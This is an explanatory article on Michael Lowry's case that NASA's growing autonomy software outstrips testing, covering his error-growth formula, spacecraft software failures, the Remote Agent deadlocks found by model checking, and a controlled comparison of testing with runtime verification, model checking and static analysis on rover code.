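# Michael Lowry on verification and validation tools for autonomous space missions

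## Lowry's argument that mission software outgrows testing

Michael Lowry is a computer scientist and Senior Scientist for Software Reliability at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. He works on the reliability of the software that runs spacecraft and aircraft. According to his official NASA biography, *Dr. Michael Lowry*, he was software architect for the agency's lunar surface systems from 2008 to 2011 and software lead in the 2010 investigation of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. From 2012 to 2015 he was chief scientist of META, a program run by the US defense research agency DARPA on designing machines that are correct from the start. Since 2015 he has led the Autonomy Operating System project, which aims to build an automated pilot for US airspace.

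In *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* (2002), an invited paper at the TACAS conference on software tools, Lowry argued that the software of future missions would grow too large and varied for testing to assure. He said NASA would need tools that generate software from specifications and tools that analyze it mathematically. The argument is his own, but the tools were largely his group's work, and he built the paper's error model with Cordell Green of the Kestrel Institute.

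Engineers check such software through verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the software meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what the mission needs. Most of this work is testing, in which engineers run the program on chosen inputs and observe what it does. Testing gives good evidence about those runs, but engineers have to assume that untried runs resemble them.

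This was a fair assumption for early Mars rovers. Controllers on Earth sent a command such as "roll ten meters forward northeast", and the rover executed it blindly. Engineers can test such a command on the ground. Lowry contrasts it with an order to navigate a kilometer towards a rock formation beyond the horizon. For that, the rover needs autonomy software, which chooses and adapts its actions in flight software instead of following a fixed list. Every rock or slope can change what the program does next. For example, twenty yes-or-no choices in a row allow about a million different runs (2^20), and forty allow about a trillion. Lowry estimates that autonomy software has "orders of magnitude" more possible execution paths than the software of his day.

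Mission software is even harder to test when it interacts with people. Lowry expected astronauts on Mars to work alongside robotic assistants that take initiative, with software that responds to a stream of human input for as long as it runs. He considered a person a far more complicated environment for software than Martian terrain. Airline autopilots already behaved in ways that confused their pilots, and investigators had linked such surprises to fatal accidents.

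*NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, 2009), a report by engineers from five NASA-affiliated centers, corrects the common belief that autonomy software is random. Given exactly the same states, the software behaves the same way every time, but nobody on Earth knows in advance which states a rover will meet.

### Four failures

Lowry supported the argument with four recent missions. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself soon after launch in 1996. Its inertial reference software, which tracked the rocket's motion, came from Ariane 4. One instruction converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was much greater than Ariane 4's, so the value did not fit. The backup system ran the same code and had the same error. The control software then processed the error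 output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The calculation had no use after liftoff, but engineers had left it running so that a late hold in the countdown would not require a long restart.

A duplicate part protects against hardware failure because two parts seldom break at the same moment. Software failures come from design errors, which every copy contains, so Lowry concluded that duplicate backups are unlikely to help. Prokop's NASA briefing *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (2022) describes the same weakness in common spacecraft designs, where three or four identical processors run the same software and vote on their outputs.

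Lowry also denied that "qualified" code is safe to reuse. Engineers can trust a bracket anywhere within a range of loads it has survived, but software does not behave so smoothly, and he called the idea of a safe operating envelope for it "fundamentally mistaken". The Ariane engineers had left out the overflow protection on that conversion to save computing time. In Lowry's view, such optimizations have often led to failure, even when engineers made them very carefully.

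Mars Pathfinder, which landed in July 1997, had a software fault that testing had missed. The spacecraft kept resetting itself and losing science data. A high-priority process that managed the data bus sometimes had to wait for a low-priority weather process to finish. If a communications process started running during that wait, it delayed the weather process, and the bus process with it, until a watchdog timer ran out and restarted the computer. This is a concurrency error, a fault that appears only when parallel processes run in a particular order. Lowry reports the later judgment that testing from the outside could not have found it, and he concludes that tests cannot come close to complete coverage of this kind of software.

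Mars Polar Lander most probably crashed in 1999 because two parts of its design that each looked correct did not work together. The designers had not realized that the legs would bounce when they unfolded 1.5 kilometers up. The jolt could trip the touchdown sensors, which set a flag in memory. At 30 meters the software began checking the flag, found it already set and shut off the engine.

Lowry misdescribes the unit error behind the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter a few months earlier, writing that an onboard calculation gave engine thrust in foot-pounds and that a program on the ground read the figure as newton-meters. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) places the error only in ground software. A program called Small Forces reported thruster impulse in pound-seconds where the interface specification required newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated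 the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft's own software correctly used metric units. It also sent velocity figures to Earth, and an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the mistake, but the navigation team did not learn of those figures until long after launch. The orbiter came within an estimated 57 kilometers of Mars, and the board put the survivable minimum at 80. Peter Norvig, whom Lowry thanks for input on his error model, sat on the board.

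The orbiter is still a fair example of failed checking. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) attributes the loss to verification and validation that did not confirm that the navigation software met its requirements. The flight software worked, so the loss is poor evidence about the size or complexity of flight software.

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* supports part of what Lowry concluded from his four cases. It examines 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, including Lowry's four. In 85 percent, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, which makes a failure harder for a backup to detect. In 40 percent, including Polar Lander, code was missing because nobody had foreseen the situation it needed to handle. Tests based on the requirements will not find missing code of this kind, and Prokop recommends tests with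 random and abnormal inputs. Such omissions are also a problem for Lowry's tools, because somebody has to state the property an analyzer should check.

### The error model

Lowry compared the flight software of six programs to show where the trend led. The table lists his line counts, those from the 2009 study, and the number of critical errors that his formula (explained below) gives for his counts.

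| Mission | Thousand lines, Lowry | Thousand lines, Dvorak | Expected critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 | 3 | 0.006 |
| Galileo | 8 | 8 | 0.02 |
| Cassini | 32 | 120 | 0.1 |
| Mars Pathfinder | 160 | 175 | 0.7 |
| Space Shuttle | 430 | 470 | 2.3 |
| International Space Station | 1,700 | 1,500 | 12 |

The two Cassini figures differ almost fourfold, and the larger one would raise that mission's expected errors from 0.1 to 0.5. Dvorak warns against reading much into such numbers because some projects count comments, library code or machine-generated code and others don't, and a short program can be more complex than a long one. The study still found that software grew about tenfold every ten years across the human and robotic missions it plotted. It found no growth trend at three centers, including Goddard, whose science missions resemble one another.

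Lowry argues that problems grow faster than the amount of code. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that technologies are riskiest when their parts interact in unexpected sequences and their processes leave no room for delay. Perrow put space missions in the worst category on both counts. In software, the number of possible interactions grows quickly as components are added. If each of S components affected every other, there would be about S² interactions.

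Real programs are sparser than that, and for a realistic exponent Lowry turned to Barry Boehm, who had fitted models of software cost and schedule to data from many projects. Cost grows faster than size, roughly as size to the power 1.2, and a main reason is the work of fixing unintended interactions between distant parts of a system. In organizations with mature, disciplined processes the exponent falls to 1.1. Lowry assumed that critical errors follow the same curve:

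E = k × (S/M)^N

E is the expected number of mission-critical errors, meaning software faults that can cause the loss of a mission. S is the number of lines of code, and M is the number of lines in a module, which he set at 100. N is Boehm's exponent, 1.2 in the baseline. The constant k comes from assuming that software of 100,000 lines has 0.4 critical errors on average. Such a program has 1,000 modules, and 1,000^1.2 is about 3,980, so k is about 0.0001.

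The formula gives 0.025 expected critical errors at 10,000 lines, 6.3 at 1 million, and 100 at 10 million. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the errors by almost 16. If errors occur independently, a mission with 200,000 lines has about a 40 percent chance of containing none, and a mission with a million lines has about one chance in 500. The graph's upper limit of 10 million lines was plausible. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) later projected about that much code for a lunar mission then planned for 2019, as Communications of the ACM reported.

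### Four remedies at a million lines

Lowry used the graph mainly to sort the possible remedies by what each does to the line.

Better management of complexity lowers N. With N at 1.1 and k unchanged, a million lines gives about 2.5 expected critical errors instead of 6.3. This result depends on holding k fixed, in which case lowering N also halves the expected errors at 100,000 lines. If the figure at 100,000 lines instead stays at 0.4, lowering N to 1.1 gives 5 expected errors at a million lines, a much smaller reduction.

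Analysis tools reduce the number of critical errors at every program size. A tool set that catches 90 percent of them leaves 0.63 critical errors, and one that catches 99 percent leaves 0.06. Lowry reported that his group's model checking, the automatic exploration of all the states a program can reach, had gone from 30 lines of code per person per day in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002. Even at the later rate, a million lines would take one person 1,000 working days. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, scales better. *Software Verification for Space Applications*, a set of slides by Lowry's Ames colleague Brat, describes an analyzer that processed the 550,000 lines of the Mars Exploration Rovers' code in about 20 hours. But it looked for only a few kinds of fault, such as reading past the end of an array. Catching 90 percent of those faults falls far short of catching 90 percent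 of all the errors that can end a mission, and it would not have prevented the loss of Pathfinder's data or of Polar Lander.

Construction tools can allow larger programs without increasing the expected number of errors. Suppose a generator turns a 100,000-line specification into a million-line program. If people make mistakes only in what they write, the expected number of errors stays at 0.4, the figure for 100,000 lines. But Lowry recognized that certification is the dominant cost of critical software, and that an authority that cannot see inside the generator will want the million lines checked anyway. His group addressed this with program synthesis, which derives code by logical inference and records the reasons for each step.

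Tolerance means trying to make the mission survive the 6.3 errors without removing them, for example by catching an overflow as it happens and carrying on. Lowry left this to other specialists and gave it the least space, though later events on Mars suggest it deserved more.

### How far to trust the numbers

Lowry states that the model "has not been validated". Its weakest step is the inference from cost to errors. Boehm measured money and time, and large projects spend part of both on finding and removing the unintended interactions. A large project that spends the full amount might therefore end up with no more critical faults per line than a small one.

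The exponent matters less than the starting assumption, however. Even with N = 1, where errors grow only in proportion to size, a million lines would have 4 expected critical errors. The high forecast comes mostly from the assumed 0.4 errors at 100,000 lines, and the evidence for that figure is thin. Lowry calls it a conservative estimate from recent missions and names three: Polar Lander, Climate Orbiter and Pathfinder. He listed all three because software had gone wrong. Pathfinder survived, and Climate Orbiter failed because of ground software, which his line count excludes.

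Dvorak reached a number close to Lowry's 6.3 by another route. A good team with a very good process leaves about one defect per thousand lines after testing, so a million lines contain about 1,000. If each step up in severity has a tenth as many defects, about 9 of them are potentially fatal. The study presents this as a thought experiment with approximate numbers. According to the study, an exceptionally good process can get down to one defect per 10,000 lines, which by the same reasoning would leave about one potentially fatal defect.

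Data that could settle the matter are scarce. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, analyzed faults from the onboard software of 18 missions, separating those that testing isolates easily from those that seem to come and go. Outsiders rarely see such records. When 1,934 reports from one NASA mission became available to them, Shape of Code's *Example of an initial analysis of some new NASA data* (2025) called the reports "a very rare sample".

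Lowry expected the next great test to be a Mars sample-return mission, most likely in 2009, with software perhaps 100 times more complex than Climate Orbiter's. NASA did not launch that mission, but the rover Curiosity, which landed in August 2012, is a reasonable substitute. GrammaTech's *Mars Curiosity Rover Searches for Signs of Life*, a case study by a supplier of analysis tools, puts the rover's software at more than 2 million lines, while a Holzmann slide reproduced by Durusau gives 3.8 million. Lowry's baseline formula yields about 15 expected critical errors for the lower count and 31 for the higher. Yet the rover landed safely and was still working four years later.

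In February 2013, about 200 Martian days after landing, part of Curiosity's flash memory failed and several software tasks hung, which kept the main computer from shutting down to let the batteries recharge. A watchdog timer should have forced a restart, but something kept resetting the timer. The lessons-learned entry *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly* calls the event "potentially mission-catastrophic" and reports that the rover could have run out of power within three to six days. It also reports that errors in the flight software had made the hardware fault worse. Controllers bypassed that software and switched to the backup computer within 16 hours. The backup had the same software and type of memory, so the engineers did not fully trust it either, much as Lowry would have predicted.

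Smaller faults followed. JPL's *New Curiosity 'Safe Mode' Status Expected to be Brief* (2013) reports that a software issue put the rover into safe mode, a protective standby state, in March 2013. An error in existing onboard software caused an unplanned reboot that November, according to Nature World News' *Curiosity Rover Back in the Game Following Software Glitch* (2013). The rover stopped again in July 2016, most likely because of a mismatch in the image-transfer software, according to JPL's *Curiosity Mars Rover Resumes Full Operations* (2016).

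That makes one grave fault and three minor ones, against a forecast of 15 or more critical errors. The difference does not refute the model, because the formula counts faults that could end a mission, and some may sit in the code for years without being triggered. Curiosity's builders also used most of Lowry's remedies. They ran static analyzers every night and model-checked critical concurrent parts of the code. For the landing, they loaded the backup computer with a simpler, separately written program, because a second copy of the main program would have offered little protection. With N at 1.1 and tools that catch 90 percent of errors, Lowry's formula gives between 0.5 and 1.1 critical errors for a program of Curiosity's size, which fits the record well.

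It fits a little too easily, because nobody measured what share of the critical errors those tools caught, and the formula can match almost any outcome if that share is unknown. The Shuttle and the Space Station are harder to reconcile with the formula. By Lowry's own table they should have had about 2 and 12 critical errors, but software had destroyed neither when he wrote, although both had crews and controllers who could step in. The direction of his argument holds up better than its numbers. Of the remedies, tolerance has the clearest support from Curiosity. In February 2013 the rover met a dangerous combination of faults that all the analysis had missed, and it survived because its designers had provided hardware commands that worked without the flight software.

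## Finding deadlocks in the AI software that flew on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 an AI program called the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, an experimental NASA probe launched seven months earlier. Within a day the program deadlocked, with two of its processes stuck waiting for each other. Lowry's group at Ames had found the same kind of error in another part of the program two years before. The case became one of his main examples of what analysis tools can do for autonomy software.

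### The Remote Agent and its tests

Ames and JPL built the Remote Agent so that controllers could give a spacecraft goals. They might ask for pictures of certain asteroids and for engine thrust 90 percent of the time over the next week, and the software would work out the commands. It had three parts:

- The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. It used a model of the spacecraft with rules such as "the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it".
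- The executive carried out the schedule. It broke each task into commands and ran many tasks at the same time.
- The diagnosis system, Livingstone, compared the commands with sensor readings to infer the state of each component. After a failure it looked for a repair or a workaround.

The development team described its testing in a validation report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000). Simulations ran 35 times faster than real time on an ordinary workstation. The most realistic testbeds used spare flight hardware and ran in real time, and the team could fit only 10 tests into four weeks on one of them. It therefore ran hundreds of tests on the less realistic platforms for each of six releases, and only 12 different tests on the two most realistic ones. Most were variations on the scenario the team expected to fly.

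Developers and testers filed 580 problem reports in two years. As the flight approached, a review board turned down more and more proposed fixes, including six of the last ten, because each fix would have required another round of testing.

Pecheur (2000), in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, points out that concurrent software can react differently to the same inputs from one test to the next. The scheduler, which decides which process runs when, may switch between processes at different moments. Its timing is part of the software's state, but testers do not control it, so running more tests does not remove the difficulty.

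### How SPIN checks every order

For the 1997 analysis, the group used SPIN, a model checker that Gerard Holzmann developed at Bell Labs. Holzmann (1997) traces SPIN to tools of the early 1980s for checking communication protocols. The user describes a system in the PROMELA language as a set of processes that share variables and send each other messages. SPIN treats each process as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

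A system state records the point each process has reached and the value of every variable. SPIN starts from the initial state and tries every step that any process could take next. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more, and it stores the states it has visited so that it explores each only once.

This takes much less work than trying every possible run. Suppose two processes take ten steps each. A scheduler can interleave them in 184,756 different orders, but there are only 121 combinations of positions (11 × 11), and the model checker visits each once. With a third such process, there are about 5.5 trillion orders and 1,331 combinations. But variables add more states. A shared counter with a thousand possible values could multiply the number by a thousand, and a program with many variables soon has more states than a computer can store. SPIN saves some work through partial-order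 reduction, which follows two steps in only one order if they do not affect each other.

The user states what should be true, either as a check at some point in the program or as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for properties over time. For example, a formula can state that whenever a property is broken, the tasks relying on it are eventually informed. SPIN negates the formula, turns the result into another automaton that accepts only runs violating the original formula, and moves this automaton in step with the program. If the automaton accepts no run of the program, the formula holds for the model. Otherwise SPIN returns an error trace, which lists the statements executed from the start of a run to the violation.

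### Five errors in 1997

Klaus Havelund, Lowry and John Penix applied SPIN to the core of the executive in April and May 1997. Tasks in the executive could conflict, for instance if one needed the camera on while another tried to turn it off. To prevent this, a task had to lock a property such as "camera on" in a table before making it true. A background process called the daemon compared the table with a database of the spacecraft's actual condition. If a locked property had failed, the daemon had to deal with the tasks relying on it.

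*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the group reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's LISP code to a 500-line PROMELA model. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details and limited the model to a few tasks and properties. The modeling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. SPIN typically took 20 seconds or less to check each model, for up to 200,000 states.

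The group checked two requirements. Each task had to release all its locks before it ended, and if a locked property failed, every task relying on it had to be stopped. One error violated the first requirement and three violated the second, all because processes interleaved in ways the programmers had not expected. The fifth error made some code run twice, which was inefficient but harmless. Lowry's 2002 paper describes all five as concurrency errors or data races, which slightly overstates the result. The Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found the errors otherwise.

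The most important error concerned how the daemon went to sleep. It slept until an event, meaning a change to the table or the database, woke it. Events could also arrive while it was busy, so the programmers gave each kind of event a counter that rose by one each time. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the counters with a total it had saved earlier. SPIN's error trace showed how this protection could fail:

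1. The daemon checks the lock table and finds no problem.
2. It compares the counters with its saved total. They match, so its next instruction is to go to sleep.
3. Before it executes that instruction, the scheduler switches to another process. A locked property fails, the database counter rises and a wake-up signal goes out. The daemon is still awake, so the signal has no effect.
4. The daemon resumes where it left off and goes to sleep. It does not look at the counters again, so it misses the event.

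The tasks relying on the failed property then carry on as if nothing had happened, unless some later event wakes the daemon.

The group proposed enclosing the comparison and the instruction to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt, so that an event can no longer arrive between them. If an event arrives before the comparison, the counters differ and the daemon checks the table again. If it arrives after the daemon has gone to sleep, the signal wakes the daemon.

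### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. California time on May 17, 1999. At about seven the next morning, controllers noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped, but the spacecraft and the rest of the software were working normally. The team gathered what data it could, ended the experiment and found the cause by late afternoon.

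The faulty code had the same form as the daemon's. A process in the executive compared an event counter with a saved value and went to sleep if they matched, with no critical section around the two steps. The consequences were worse this time because two processes depended on each other. The first, when awake, sent the signal that the second was waiting for, and the second produced the events that woke the first. Once the first had missed an event and gone to sleep, neither could wake the other.

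The deadlock had not occurred in over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. The Remote Agent team quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft, because the correction had received little testing and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. On Friday, May 21, the Remote Agent ran a six-hour scenario with the faulty code still in place and met its remaining objectives.

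The 1997 analysis could not have caught this second error, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis ended. Lowry's group was evaluating model checking and had neither the assignment nor the staff to check the whole executive. But the group had identified the pattern and the remedy in 1997, so a coding rule, or a search of new code for unprotected waits, might have caught the error without a model checker.

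Bernard and colleagues drew a different lesson. Their tests had concentrated on the models of the spacecraft and exercised the underlying reasoning software only as a side effect. They recommended formal methods for that software, which stays the same from one mission to the next, so NASA could spread the high cost over several missions.

### A weekend search

On the Friday of the second run, the Remote Agent team gave Lowry's group the executive's source code and challenged the group to find the error. The group called this a "clean room" experiment because its members had no contact that week with the people who had debugged the software. They did know that the fault involved "handshaking" between a planner process and an executive process, and that data from the spacecraft had been enough to identify it.

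They split into two teams. The first read the code, a subsystem of 10,000 lines by Lowry's count, and extracted about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday it passed these to the second team without saying where it suspected the error. The second team wrote a small model of the code in Java, and on Sunday morning the group's new tool, Java PathFinder, found the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

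Members of both teams recognized the pattern from 1997 and said this "contributed greatly" to narrowing the search. People found the suspect code by reading it, and the model checker then showed that the deadlock could occur. This was valuable because a suspicion about timing is very hard to confirm by testing, but it is weak evidence that the tool could have found the error in 10,000 lines without human help.

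### From SPIN to Java PathFinder

Most of the work in 1997 had gone into rewriting LISP by hand, so the group built Java PathFinder, which at first just translated Java programs into PROMELA for SPIN. The group chose Java partly because LISP's future at NASA was doubtful.

Translation was fundamentally limited because object-oriented programs create objects and processes as they run, and SPIN cannot handle this unless somebody sets a maximum number in advance, as Artho, Pařízek and colleagues explain in *JPF*, a history of Java PathFinder. In 2000 the group rebuilt the tool around its own Java virtual machine, a program that executes compiled Java code. The tool now runs the program being checked directly. When it reaches a choice, such as which process goes next, it saves the complete state, including all the objects in memory, and follows one option. Later it returns to the saved state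 and follows another.

Such states can be very large. Lowry reports that compression cut the memory they need about tenfold. Symmetry reduction, which treats two states as equal if they differ only in where their objects are stored in memory, often cut the number of states tenfold. The group could also spread the states over several workstations, steer the search with heuristics, and use slicing to remove code that doesn't affect the property being checked.

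The largest reductions in the number of states often came from abstraction, which replaces a program with a simpler one. The Remote Agent's event counters, for example, could rise without limit, so the number of states had no limit either. But the faulty code only checked whether a counter equaled a saved value, so an abstraction tool can replace the numbers with a single yes-or-no variable for "equal". If the counter rises when the two are equal, the variable changes to "no". If they were already different, they may or may not be equal after the rise, so the model checker tries both possibilities. This method keeps every real error but can add false ones, which someone then has to rule out.

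Lowry credits all this work for his group's rise from 30 to 1,000 lines of code per person per day. The 30 is plausible for 1997, since 3,000 lines in 12 person-weeks is 50 lines per person per working day. He does not say which programs the 1,000 figure comes from.

### The Honeywell case

The group's next example came from aviation. Aircraft makers were moving towards running many programs on a single computer, with an operating system that guarantees each program its own memory and processor time. In 1998 Honeywell asked the group whether model checking could find errors that testing had missed in DEOS, an operating system of this kind.

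The US Federal Aviation Administration requires tests of critical flight software to reach 100 percent Modified Condition/Decision Coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Honeywell worried that even full coverage would not guarantee each program its allotted time, and it already knew of a timing error that testing had not exposed. Full coverage can miss such an error because it measures only which decisions the tests have exercised, and the error may occur only after a particular sequence of events.

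As with the Remote Agent, the group was not told what the error was. It modeled Honeywell's DEOS in Java and found a subtle mistake in how the system managed its processes' time budgets. Honeywell then set up its own model-checking team, which is better evidence of the method's value than the group's own enthusiasm. Lowry describes the work in his 2002 paper, but Penix, Willem Visser and three co-authors published the analysis.

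### What these checks left out

In 1997 the group used their judgment to simplify the executive and did not prove that the model kept all the program's errors. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that they may have left some out. Every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code, so those errors were real, but finding no errors in the model would have been much weaker evidence that the program had none. In the weekend search and the DEOS case, Java PathFinder also checked a hand-written Java model rather than the original code.

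A model checker also needs a model of whatever the software reacts to. In 2001 a summer student at Ames modeled an autopilot together with its pilot and found a scenario where the aircraft climbs or descends past the altitude the pilot chose. Results like this depend on how accurately the model represents what pilots do.

Modeling took so much effort that the group checked only selected parts, about 3,000 lines in 1997 and 700 in 1999. In Lowry's error model, by contrast, analysis tools remove a share of the critical errors in an entire program.

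### Java PathFinder today

NASA released Java PathFinder as open source in 2005, and outside developers now maintain it with NASA's former users. The Ames group's web page, NASA's *Robust Software Engineering*, still lists it among the group's tools and names Lowry as chief scientist. Artho and colleagues describe it as a bug-finding tool rather than a verifier in the strict sense, because by default it takes shortcuts that can miss errors. Users can switch these off, but the search may then be much slower. Artho and Visser write in *Java Pathfinder at SV-COMP 2019* that the core tool does not check temporal logic, though extensions can add this.

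Keeping Java PathFinder up to date with Java has taken much of its developers' time. After a year of adapting it to Java 11, about three quarters of its own tests still failed, and the remaining work took four more years. Khawaja (2025), in *Google Summer of Code 2025 Final Work Product*, reports adding support for important features of Java 17. Shenoy and Furia (2026), in *Petrify*, call Java PathFinder mature but present a method that handles new versions of Java more easily.

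Researchers have also used Java PathFinder to check programs written by AI. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, gave 23 language models 115 problems that required concurrent Java programs, and used Java PathFinder to look for deadlocks, data races and other faults. They had to limit the number of processes and loop repetitions to keep the number of states manageable. The best model, OpenAI's since superseded GPT-5, passed on 77 percent of the problems at the first attempt. The researchers then inspected 115 passing programs from across all the models and found that nine were wrong. Four of the nine passed the wrong variables during execution, a mistake Java PathFinder had not been set up to look for.

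## Comparing runtime verification and model checking with testing on rover software

The Remote Agent and DEOS cases showed that model checking can find errors that testing has missed. Neither was a fair comparison, because the testers and model checkers did not have the same code and the same amount of time. Lowry's group at Ames then ran an experiment in which they did. Brat, Giannakopoulou, Lowry and colleagues describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (2004). As far as they knew, it was the first controlled experiment to compare such tools with testing on a program of realistic size.

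### The rover and its seeded errors

The program was the plan executive of K9, an experimental rover at Ames. It received a plan made up of tasks, with rules about when each task could start and had to end. In one simple plan, the first of two drives, drive1, had to end within 20 seconds. The second, drive2, had to start within 10 seconds of the end of drive1 and finish between 1 and 30 seconds after that. If drive1 failed, the rover still had to attempt drive2. The executive ran as a set of processes that exchanged signals and shared data, which exposed it to the same kinds of concurrency error as the Remote Agent.

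The executive had about 35,000 lines of C++, of which 9,600 implemented its core functions. The tools could not process C++, so the researchers translated the core into 7,300 lines of Java, simplifying some components. They also made a C version for static analysis.

They then took old errors from the developers' records and put them back into the code. Ten were usable: four deadlocks, one data race and five "plan errors", in which the executive broke the rules of a plan. The developers had already found all ten once, so these errors were probably easier than most to find by ordinary testing, which if anything favored the testers.

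Four teams of two people each used one method: testing, runtime verification, model checking or static analysis. The researchers released three successive versions of the program, each with seven of the seeded errors, and each team had 16 hours per version, for a total of 384 person-hours. Participants reported every hour how they had spent their time, and they could ask the organizers questions only through a mailing list, to prevent accidental hints.

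### How the runtime tools work

The runtime verification team had two tools. The first, JPaX, can find signs of a deadlock in a run that didn't deadlock. Suppose process A takes lock 1 and then lock 2, while process B takes lock 2 and then lock 1. In a test, A may finish before B starts, and nothing goes wrong. But in another run, A may take lock 1 and B may take lock 2, and then each waits forever for the lock the other holds.

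JPaX records the order in which each process takes its locks. In the harmless run, A took lock 2 while holding lock 1 and B did the reverse, so JPaX reports a possible deadlock. Someone then has to read the code to check whether A and B can run at the same time.

JPaX looks for data races by checking whether all the processes that use a shared variable hold at least one lock in common while using it. If one process holds locks 1 and 2 and another holds only lock 2, lock 2 protects the variable. If a third process uses the variable without holding any lock, no lock protects it for all three, and JPaX reports a possible race even if the processes did not collide in that run.

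The second tool, DBRover, checks a run against formulas in a temporal logic with time limits. One formula for the plan above requires that whenever drive1 ends, drive2 starts within 10 seconds. If drive1 ends at second 18, DBRover reports a violation unless drive2 starts by second 28. DBRover can check many more kinds of property than JPaX, but a tester has to write the formulas for each plan and insert code that sends the relevant events to the tool.

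### What the teams found

The table shows which teams found three of the four seeded deadlocks, the data race and the plan errors. It leaves out static analysis because that team worked on different code and looked for different errors.

| Seeded error | Testing | Runtime verification | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtle deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
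| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in all three versions | Found only in the third version |
| Plan errors | Found the fewest | Found the most | In between |

The testers did badly on concurrency errors, even though they had guessed these would be the program's weak point and looked for them first. They ran the program on two operating systems and two versions of the Java virtual machine, hoping that a different scheduler would expose errors. They also set out to write malformed plans, such as one with an end time before its start time. But they did not try the combinations systematically, and they missed both seeded errors that malformed plans would have triggered.

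The runtime verification team ran JPaX first on every new version and usually found a deadlock and the data race within a day. JPaX raised no false alarms. It missed the most complex deadlock because its analysis covers only locks, and the processes in that deadlock were waiting for a signal. The processes in the Remote Agent's deadlock were also waiting for signals, so this analysis would not have caught it either.

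The team found DBRover less useful. They described writing formulas as "consistent overhead" and often read the program's printed output instead, which was enough for such small plans. Their lead in finding plan errors therefore came largely from the same method the testers used. One of the team's two members was unusually good at finding errors by reading code, and came to know the program about as well as its developer did. Because the teams had only two people each, nobody can separate the effect of that person's skill from the effect of the tools.

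The model-checking team used Java PathFinder. To limit the number of states, the organizers had supplied an abstraction in which every operation on time could have any result. The team found an error immediately, then spent hours working out that the error trace was spurious, because the abstraction had allowed timings that could not occur. The error was real, but the program could not reach it by the path in the trace. The team then wrote a more realistic model of time, which could miss some errors but saved the team from investigating many false ones.

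The organizers had also written a "universal planner" to generate every possible plan up to a certain size. It contained a mistake and left some plans out, so the team missed one of the plan errors until the last version.

Much of this was initial effort. After the first version, the model-checking team spent less time on preparation and had fewer false alarms. Brat and colleagues conclude that a long project could recover the initial effort. They recommend runtime verification as one of the first methods to try on new code because it needs little preparation.

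### Eighteen errors nobody had planted

The teams also reported 3 deadlocks and 15 plan errors that the organizers had not known about. The testers exposed two of the deadlocks in the last version by changing process priorities and adding pauses. Some of these 18 errors may be the same error showing up in different ways. The organizers could not tell, so they left all 18 out of the comparison.

This matters because model checking did worse than the other methods on the unplanted errors. It found only two of them, and another team also found each of those two. Testing and runtime verification found all the rest, with little overlap between them. If most of the 18 were separate errors, the model checkers found the hardest planted errors but missed most of the unplanted ones, which a project manager would care about at least as much.

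However, when the model checker Java PathFinder found an error, it had the advantage of producing an error trace. The testers often reported strange behavior without identifying its cause, so the organizers had to work out what had gone wrong.

### Static analysis and its warnings

The fourth team used PolySpace Verifier, a commercial static analyzer for C programs. It looks for operations that can fail, such as dividing by zero, reading a variable that has no value yet or reading past the end of an array. It colors each such operation:

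- Red operations fail on every path that reaches them.
- Green operations never fail.
- Gray operations are unreachable.
- Orange operations fail on some paths but not others, or the tool could not decide.

The orange warnings overwhelmed the team. They had no way to mark a warning as false, so they reviewed the same ones repeatedly. They tried to reduce the number of warnings by adding assertions to the code, but the tool could not make precise use of them. The team reported many false errors and overlooked some obvious real ones. A long analysis usually took about eight hours, and one took 23. The computers did not have enough memory for the tool's most precise setting.

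The warnings did lead the team to read the code closely and find four logic errors that PolySpace was not designed to detect. Brat and colleagues conclude that users of such a tool need to understand its algorithms. This is an obstacle for Lowry's idea of analysis tools that remove most critical errors from large programs, because people still have to judge an analyzer's warnings, however fast it runs.

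### How far the results reach

The paper does not claim that its results apply to other programs or people. Each method had only two users, and the organizers gave each method to the people who knew it best. One of the participants using model checking had helped develop Java PathFinder, and several others were writing doctoral theses on formal methods. Ordinary flight software engineers would probably have needed more time to get the same results. The Java program was also a simplified translation of the real executive.

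The tools' developers also helped run the comparison. Klaus Havelund and Willem Visser, who worked on JPaX and Java PathFinder, and Doron Drusinsky, who developed DBRover, co-wrote the paper with others. They were frank about the problems with all three tools, but a repeat of the comparison by outsiders would be more convincing.

The experiment supports Lowry's claim that testing is a poor way to find concurrency errors. It provides little evidence about the proportions in his error model, where tools catch 90 or 99 percent of critical errors. Ten planted errors are far too few to establish such a figure, and most were not shown to be able to end a mission.

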